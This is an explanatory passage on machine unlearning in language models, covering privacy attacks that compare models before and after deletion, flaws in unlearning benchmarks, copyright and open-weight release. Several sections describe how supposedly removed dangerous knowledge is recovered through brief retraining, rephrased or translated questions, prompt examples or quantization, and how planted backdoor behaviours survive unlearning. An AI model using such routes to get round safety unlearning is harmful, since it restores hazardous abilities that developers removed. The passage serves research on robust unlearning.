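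Unlearning can itself reveal who asked for it. In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker who can query a classifier before and after a record is deleted. The attacker first trains pairs of similar models, one with certain records and one without, to learn how a model's confidence changes when a record is removed. The attacker then looks for the same change in the real classifier.

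For one classifier that generalized well, an ordinary membership test had an AUC of about 0.5, no better than guessing. Comparing the model before and after the deletion raised the AUC to 0.89. In that case, a person's request for deletion made a practically undetectable record easy to detect. The attack works even if the developer retrains from scratch, because the retraining standard covers only the new model, not what the old and new models reveal together.

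Chen and colleagues found that the attack still worked when the developer deleted several records at once or added new ones at the same time. It failed when the classifier gave its answer without a confidence value, or when the developer trained it with differential privacy. The experiments tested only classifiers, so the size of the risk for language models is uncertain. The attacker needs the versions of the model from before and after the deletion, which is easy to arrange if the company published the weights of the first.

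A company can also satisfy some privacy demands without removing anything. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice, which required Google to hide certain search results from users in the EU but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. But even exact deletion doesn't stop a model from inferring someone's illness from other details.

### Text that should look unseen

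In an extraction test, a text counts as unlearned if the model is no more likely to produce it than comparable text that was not in its training data. The matched comparison of Cooper and colleagues can support a claim of memorization but cannot rule it out, so a developer can claim only that the model was not detectably more likely to produce the text than the comparison text under the prompts used.

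A score can also be too low. Suppose a model gives the endings of 99 unseen articles probabilities between 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻²⁰. After gradient-based forgetting, it gives the ending of the removed article a probability of 10⁻⁹⁰. The usual test checks only for unusually high scores, so it misses this, yet the low score makes the article easy to identify as one the developer tried to hide. A model retrained without the article would have given its ending a probability in the same range as the other 99.

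Existing unlearning benchmarks do not consistently compare the unlearned model with a retrained one. Yoon and colleagues explain that the MUSE benchmark makes this comparison when it tests for membership. Its test for memorized passages, however, gives better scores for less overlap with the original text, so a model that refuses every question does very well. Another benchmark, TOFU, compares its results with a retrained model throughout, but several later papers used its questions without that comparison.

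### Scores on leaked problems

On a contaminated benchmark, unlearning should remove any advantage the model has on problems it has seen over those it hasn't. The model that solved 90% of 100 leaked puzzles and 60% of 100 others scored 75% overall. After successful unlearning, it should solve 60% of each set. If it has instead learned to refuse the leaked puzzles, it will solve none of them and score 30% overall, which is a worse estimate of its ability than the original 75%.

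Equal scores on the trained and untrained halves of a benchmark are not enough to show that a model has unlearned the trained half. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of the MuSR murder mysteries, its scores were inflated on both halves, so the trained half had no lead for unlearning to remove. Only a comparison with the model before that training, or with one retrained without the mysteries, shows how far accuracy should fall after unlearning.

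Yoon and colleagues make the same point about a model trained without permission on another company's worked solutions to mathematical problems. If the solutions improved the model's general mathematical ability, a model retrained without them would be worse at mathematics, and a properly unlearned model must be worse too. Testing only the original problems would miss this, so they recommend also testing new problems that require the same skill.

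Current methods may not be able to remove such general effects. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments with poisoned data, training examples planted to give a model a hidden behavior. Unlearning often failed to remove the behavior even when the forget set consisted entirely of the planted examples. Triantafillou and colleagues cite related work in which methods designed for a complete list of corrupted examples failed badly when researchers had found only some of them. Benchmark designers seldom need unlearning, though, because they can write new questions.

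### Dangerous knowledge that comes back

Safety evaluators want to know whether anyone can recover a dangerous ability. A membership test is of little use to them, since a model may have learned a technique without being trained on the papers in the forget set.

Deeb and Roger define the removal of a fact in terms of information. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If U(θ) is the unlearned model's weights and Y the correct answer, removal requires

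I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

which means that nobody could use the weights to work out which year is right. The definition applies only to facts that people can't guess from general knowledge.

To test this, they took sets of independent facts, made a model forget all of them, and then retrained it on four fifths. Since none of these facts helps anyone guess the others, correct answers about the remaining fifth must come from information still in the weights. They compared the result with the original model after the same retraining:

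recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model.

For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method tested, including RMU and gradient-based forgetting. For example, if the original model answered 80% of the held-out questions correctly, the unlearned model would answer at least 70% correctly after recovery. Most of the facts usually came back even when unlearning was allowed to considerably damage the model's other knowledge.

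The results differed for invented birthdays, which the researchers had added by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was still high with RMU but below 35% with gradient-based forgetting. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31% accuracy after the same retraining, so the facts were independent. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easier to reverse. Benchmarks that first teach a model fictional facts, as TOFU does, may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

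A low recovery rate doesn't prove removal either, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model. Deeb and Roger tried to build such a case by training a model to conceal some people's birthdays but not others'. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35% before retraining and 83% after. The test cannot easily measure general abilities such as programming, because programming problems are rarely independent.

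Other researchers have restored unlearned knowledge with even less effort. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested RMU and another method. They found that rewording the questions or adding a few examples to the prompt could increase accuracy more than tenfold, and that training on unrelated material restored almost all of the original performance. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that later studies consistently found that unlearned models still leak forgotten information when people rephrase or translate a question. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) describes similar evidence that small amounts of training, or relevant material in the prompt, can restore what a model had supposedly lost. Researchers are still trying to develop more durable methods, for example in *Robust LLM Unlearning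 Against Relearning Attacks* (2026).

These findings explain why the early tests of CUT were too optimistic. Li and colleagues could not read the forgotten answers from the model's internal signals, and a seven-hour automated search found no prompt that revealed them. Deeb and Roger note that RMU models also resist attempts to read their internal signals, yet people have obtained the information by other means.

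Even if knowledge were completely removed from a model, a user could supply it again in the prompt, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues named "ununlearning" in 2024. Bogen and colleagues explain that the model can then reason with the knowledge, perhaps as well as if nobody had removed it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models are evidence for this, since they could answer questions about biology papers when given the abstracts. Only a user who already has a document containing the knowledge can do this, but if that user can't understand the document, the model may provide the help that safety evaluators worry about. Multiple-choice tests such as WMDP don't measure this.

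### A character without its pictures

The copyright test is whether a model's output is substantially similar to protected expression, and perhaps also whether the weights contain a copy. A model retrained without the unlicensed works can still fail the test for outputs. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses. Those pictures included personal photographs from places like Disney World, and when prompted with "Mickey Mouse", CommonCanvas still drew a recognizable version of the character.

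A developer might argue in court that a work did not cause an output because a model retrained without the work still produced it. Bogen and colleagues reject this reasoning because copies and adaptations of the work may remain in the training data. They are also cautious about concluding that the work caused the output if the retrained model does not produce it, since two training runs on the same data can lead to noticeably different outputs.

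A model that has unlearned a story's exact wording can still reproduce its plot and characters. After unlearning the text of "The Tide Clerk" by gradient ascent, a model may stop producing Output A, the first 300 words, and become more likely to produce Output B, the close retelling. A broader filter would block the retelling but might also block a lawful parody. No program can reliably decide which outputs a court would find substantially similar.

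Filters do not answer a claim about the weights, at least under the Munich court's reasoning. Methods that change the weights are harder to judge. If brief training on other songs restored an unlearned lyric, the lyric's owner could argue that the model had contained a copy all along. Deeb and Roger tested short facts, not whole lyrics, so their recovery rate may not hold for lyrics. Lemley and Cooper predict that courts will look at how easily people can extract a work. If so, a developer who made extraction difficult might win even though some of the text remained in the model.

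### One article, removed and still known

Suppose a newspaper reports that someone broke into a waterworks' control computers. The article names the engineer on duty, mentions his epilepsy and describes the security flaw that the intruder used. Two other newspapers and a public inquiry report the same facts in their own words. The first newspaper demands that a developer remove its article from a model's training data, and the developer retrains the model from scratch without it. When asked about the break-in, the new model's answer still includes the engineer's name, his epilepsy and the flaw, but none of the article's wording.

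| What someone wants from the removal | Result |
|---|---|
| A model equivalent to one that never had the article | Success |
| No copying of the article's protected expression | Success |
| No disclosure of the engineer's illness | Failure |
| No help with attacks that use the same flaw | Failure |
| A fair benchmark question about the break-in | Depends on the question |

Yoon and colleagues regard the model's answers as correct behavior under the retraining standard, because the model learned the facts from sources the developer may still use. If the developer instead trained the old model to refuse questions about the break-in, that model would fail the standard, because a retrained model would answer them. The refusals might satisfy the engineer, at least until someone found a prompt that got around them.

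If the engineer objected only to the use of this article, the developer has complied. But if he wants nobody to learn about his epilepsy from the model, the developer has to remove the other three reports too or block the answer. A model retrained without any of the four reports may invent facts about him.

In a benchmark, asking what happened at the waterworks is fair, because the question tests whether the model knows the answer, even if it learned it from another newspaper. A question that describes the control system and asks the model to find the flaw is no longer a good test of security skills, because the other reports contain the solution. The removal has failed for that purpose.

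### Hosted models and open weights

Suppressing outputs may be enough when a company runs the model on its own servers. Yoon and colleagues accept that many people care only about exposure, and that reliably keeping the model from revealing the information is then a reasonable goal. Bogen and colleagues think output suppression is often what people really want. They suggest that courts and regulators might expect reasonable efforts instead of perfect results. Deeb and Roger likewise concede that, for safety, making information hard enough to get may be sufficient.

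In this setting, users can retrain the model only if the company offers that service, and the company can check a customer's retrained version before making it available. It can also watch for suspicious prompts and correct the filter when one gets through. Li and colleagues suggest giving ordinary users the unlearned model and approved researchers the original, so that vaccine developers would still have a model with virology knowledge. This defense covers only outputs, so it does not help a company whose legal problem is the copy or personal data in its weights.

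Publishing the weights removes most of these advantages. Bogen and colleagues point out that filters on the company's servers don't come with the download, and other companies would have to build their own. Anyone can do the kind of retraining that recovered 88% of the accuracy in Deeb and Roger's experiments. Users may also recover information by accident. Yoon and colleagues cite evidence that quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that a model fits on a smaller computer, can bring back unlearned material.

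The company also can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. If it later unlearns Susan's number and publishes a new version, the old one still contains the number, and comparing the two could reveal what she asked the company to remove. Before releasing an open model, the developer therefore has to leave hazardous or private text out of the training data, or retrain without it. Neither prevents users from putting the same text into the prompt.
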